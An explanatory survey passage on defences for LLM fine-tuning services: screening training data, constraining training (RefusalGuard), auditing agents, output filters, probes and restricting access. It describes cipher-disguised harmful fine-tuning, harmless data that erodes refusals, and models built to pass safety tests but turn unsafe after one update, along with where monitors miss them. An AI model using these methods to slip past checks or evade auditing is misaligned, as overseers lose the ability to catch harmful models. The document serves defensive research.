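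This works only if the classifier can recognise the harm. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested OpenAI's standard content classifier on seven sets of disguised harmful material. The classifier caught nothing in six sets and 0.2% in the seventh. A general-purpose language model told to look for disguised content caught everything in five sets, but only 81% and 46% in the other two. Better classifiers can't solve the whole problem. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that checking examples one at a time is not enough to prevent misuse of fine-tuning.

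Screening for harmful content also misses maths problems that happen to weaken refusals. To catch those, the host would have to estimate each example's effect on the model. *DataShield* (2026) does this using the layer that matters most for safety. It finds a direction in that layer's internal activity that corresponds to complying with requests, measures how far each training example shifts the model along that direction, and removes the examples with the largest shifts.

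Other attempts to pick out safe examples have had limited success. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, then trained Llama on the 100 that looked safest. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, the rate was 66.7%. On the version of Llama with the most safety training, the second method's "safest" examples led to a higher attack success rate than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

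*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tried a similar idea on models that take speech as input, training them on the examples least similar to harmful content. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni, still became easier to misuse under most conditions. Its attack success rate was only 0.19% before fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that almost any training would raise such a low rate. These results suggest that choosing data carefully can reduce the loss of safety without preventing it, though they don't test DataShield's own scores.

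### Constraining the training

The host of a managed job controls the training program, so it can limit how the examples change the model. The simplest limit is to train an adapter instead of all the weights. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this prevented most of the damage from 100 examples, but a much smaller share of the damage from 5,000.

They also tried a first-order method called ASAM, which, like forward-only training, favours flat regions of the loss. After 100 examples, it lowered the attack success rate from 75.4% to 63.3% on Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% on Qwen. After 5,000, it made almost no difference on either model. This is another reason to doubt that flatness on an ordinary task reliably protects refusals.

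RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method, targets refusals more directly. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small edits to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Before training, it finds a few directions in the hidden states that are associated with refusing. It then minimises

task loss + λ × (average of ‖Pδ‖²),

where δ is the edit to a hidden state, P keeps only the part of δ that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). An edit of (0.3, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09. An edit of (0, 0.5) is just as long but has no penalty, so the model can still learn by moving in that direction.

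The next table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA training on harmless data. It shows the lowest and highest attack success rates across three sets of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 34.0–39.0 | 3.5–5.0 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
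| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 33.0–38.0 | 4.0–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | 39.0–46.0 | 5.0–7.0 | 78.0 | 74.3 |

This is a large gain in safety for a loss of two to four points in accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because LoRA edits weights while RefusalGuard edits hidden states, but another test does. With λ at zero, Llama's attack success rate was 41%. Raising λ to 0.1 lowered the rate to 12% and reduced task performance by about one point. At 0.5, the rate was 7% and the loss in task performance was about three points.

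RefusalGuard also remained effective when Asif and Amiri trained models on ten harmful examples. The attack success rate on Llama stayed at or below 2%, compared with 69% to 75% for LoRA. Task performance dropped more in this test, with accuracy on school maths nine points below LoRA's.

Results like these need testing against attackers who know about the defence. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that several earlier methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning looked strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

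Other proposals differ in what they require from the host:

- *Antibody* (2026) assumes that the host fully controls the fine-tuning and that an unknown share of the user's data is harmful. It tries to weaken the influence of the harmful examples' gradients.
- *Safety Anchor* (2026) assumes that the host can't inspect the user's data. It relies on a fixed set of high-risk questions, different from those in the user's data.
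- *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) strengthens the model during its original safety training. The host doesn't need to see any user's data or change the fine-tuning service, and the finished model runs at the same speed.

A host could also repair the model after a fine-tuning job. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. General ability mostly stayed the same, though one model lost more than ten points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

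They argue that repair is easy because the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning and has only stopped refusing them. Copying the internal activity at the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* is less optimistic about relying on repair, because the host may not know what changed in the model or whether the user will fine-tune it again.

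### Testing the finished model

The host can test a tuned model before letting anyone use it, regardless of what happened during training. Microsoft does this on Azure after training and before deployment. OpenAI also tests tuned models, and its tests can change without customers knowing why. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

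A fixed list of harmful requests can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, several harmful models seemed fairly safe on a standard test and showed harmful behavior only when the test matched their training. They therefore built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after training, and design its own tests. They ran it 20 times on each of eight harmful and five harmless jobs, using Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that scored above the alarm threshold, at three false-alarm rates.

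| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and tests it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and its own code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent with all the tools caught each of the eight attacks at least once. But its 56.2% detection rate was measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is one false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools. Allowing that one false alarm raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. The experiment included only five harmless jobs, so the false-alarm rate on a real service could be quite different.

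Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be too high. Suppose a host receives 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is harmful. The agent would flag about 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be harmful. The host would need people or further tests to identify the harmful jobs among those flagged.

Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. For example, the model trained on a low-resource language sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful. The host may want to know this even if the customer meant no harm.

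Running several audits of the same job may help. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten separate audits and continue the investigation. Using only the training data and conversations with the two models, this method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. They still consider it too weak for production use because attackers would often get through.

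### Why passing a test doesn't cover the next update

Bakman and colleagues proved that no test based only on a base model's inputs and outputs, even one with unlimited questions, can justify a host in trusting the model after later fine-tuning.

The reason is that two models can behave identically and still respond differently to training. For example, two models might each multiply their input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. The first has both weights at 1, and the second has *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no one can tell them apart by querying them. After one training step on an input of 1 with a correct answer of 2, using squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, the first model's output for that input rises to 1.04 and the second's rises to 3.00.

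The proof does the same with whole layers. It multiplies one layer's weights by a matrix A and the next layer's by the inverse of A, so the outputs stay the same but the gradients change. With enough weights, A can be chosen so that one training step on a given harmless dataset makes the model produce a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of the model's hidden weights.

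Bakman and colleagues then trained language models to behave safely until their next update. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to one set of harmful requests, before and after a single training step on harmless data.

| Model | Before the step | After a step on general instructions | After a step on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, deliberately fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 92.3 |
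| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, deliberately fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 85.3 |

Before the step, the fragile version of Mistral looked safer than the original. A step on school maths did much less damage than one on the general instructions, which came from the dataset used to make the models fragile.

This result is about what tests can guarantee, and it doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training, and *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, an informal account of the work, calls it unlikely. Building the fragile models also required control of the training procedure, which the user of a managed job doesn't have. Bakman and colleagues leave attacks that use only data to future work. Unlike the models in the proof, the fragile models didn't behave exactly like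 the originals before the step, so a broad enough test might have exposed them.

A host can largely avoid the problem by testing the model each job produces instead of relying on tests of the starting model. If a customer trains a tuned model further, the host needs to test it again.

### Filtering what the model produces

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a separate program that filters its requests and responses. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away* therefore suggests relying more on such external safeguards, though it says more capable models will probably get better at fooling them.

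However, a separate filter may be unable to interpret the text it checks, as the tests of the content classifier showed. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared two alternatives that rely on the tuned model's ability to interpret the text. One is to ask the tuned model whether a message is harmful. This caught between 87% and almost 100% of the disguised material, depending on the set, but the paper warns that an attacker could train the model to give misleading answers.

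The other alternative is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity as input. The researchers trained one on layer 32 of several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. It converted a weighted sum of the activity at the last token into a probability that the text was harmful. It detected everything in the four sets of disguised material that resembled its training data. In three sets with forms of disguise it had not seen, it detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5%. On models tuned for ordinary purposes, it classified at least 99.6% of the test messages correctly. It also adds very little computation.

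The probe did poorly on disguised material when it was trained only on plain text, but much better once one kind of disguise was added to its training data. The researchers didn't test it against people trying to defeat it. That test matters because the probe reads the activity of a model that the user has helped to train, which makes it less independent than a separate filter.

### Restricting who may train

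A host can also limit fine-tuning to customers it knows, or stop offering it. According to the research institute Stanford HAI, by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to do so. Stanford HAI argued in a policy brief that such customisation fundamentally conflicts with the models' built-in safeguards. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down.

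None of these studies measures how much such restrictions reduce misuse. They could plausibly deter people who don't want a host to know who they are, which a price of $0.20 would not do. But they do little about accidental damage, because a trusted customer's maths problems can weaken refusals as much as a stranger's. They also shut out new customers with legitimate uses, so they may burden honest users more than any of the other checks.

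### The same checks on forward-only training

A host might use forward-only training for its own fine-tuning jobs to save memory. Nobody appears to have tested these checks on such a service, so the answers below are inferences from how each check works.

| Check | Would it work the same way? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the text of the examples | Yes | The host does it before training starts |
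| Ranking examples by their gradients | No | The host would have to run backpropagation as well |
| Training only an adapter | The limit is the same, but the protection may differ | Forward-only steps add random changes |
| Penalising edits along refusal directions | Probably, but with more noise | A forward pass is enough to calculate the penalty |
| Testing the finished model | Yes | The test examines the model's behaviour |
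| Filtering with a separate program | Yes | The filter reads text and doesn't use the tuned weights |
| Reading internal activity with a probe | Uncertain | Random weight changes could alter the activity it reads |
| Restricting who may train | Yes | The host decides before training starts |

Asif and Amiri used gradients to train with RefusalGuard's penalty, but a host can also use it in forward-only fine-tuning by adding it to the loss in each forward pass. Suppose the task loss is 0.456 when the trained parameters are shifted one way and 0.452 when they are shifted the other way, and ε is 0.001. The projected gradient is then 2. If the penalties are 0.01 and 0.03 and λ is 0.1, the totals become 0.457 and 0.455, and the projected gradient falls to 1. Training still moves in the direction that helps the task, but only half as far, because that direction also disturbs refusals. The penalty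 protects refusals only on average, so a single noisy step could still move the hidden states along the refusal directions, and later steps would have to correct it.

*Antibody* would need more changes, since it works on the gradients of harmful examples, which forward-only training never calculates separately.

Tests of the finished model would need to cover ordinary abilities as well as refusals, because random weight changes can damage the model.

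The host would also still have to test the model after every job. Bakman and colleagues' proof covers a step that uses the exact gradient, but the two-weight example behaves much the same way with an estimated gradient. If both weights shift in the direction (1, 1), one forward-only step changes the first model's output from 1 to 1.08 and the second's from 1 to 3.08.
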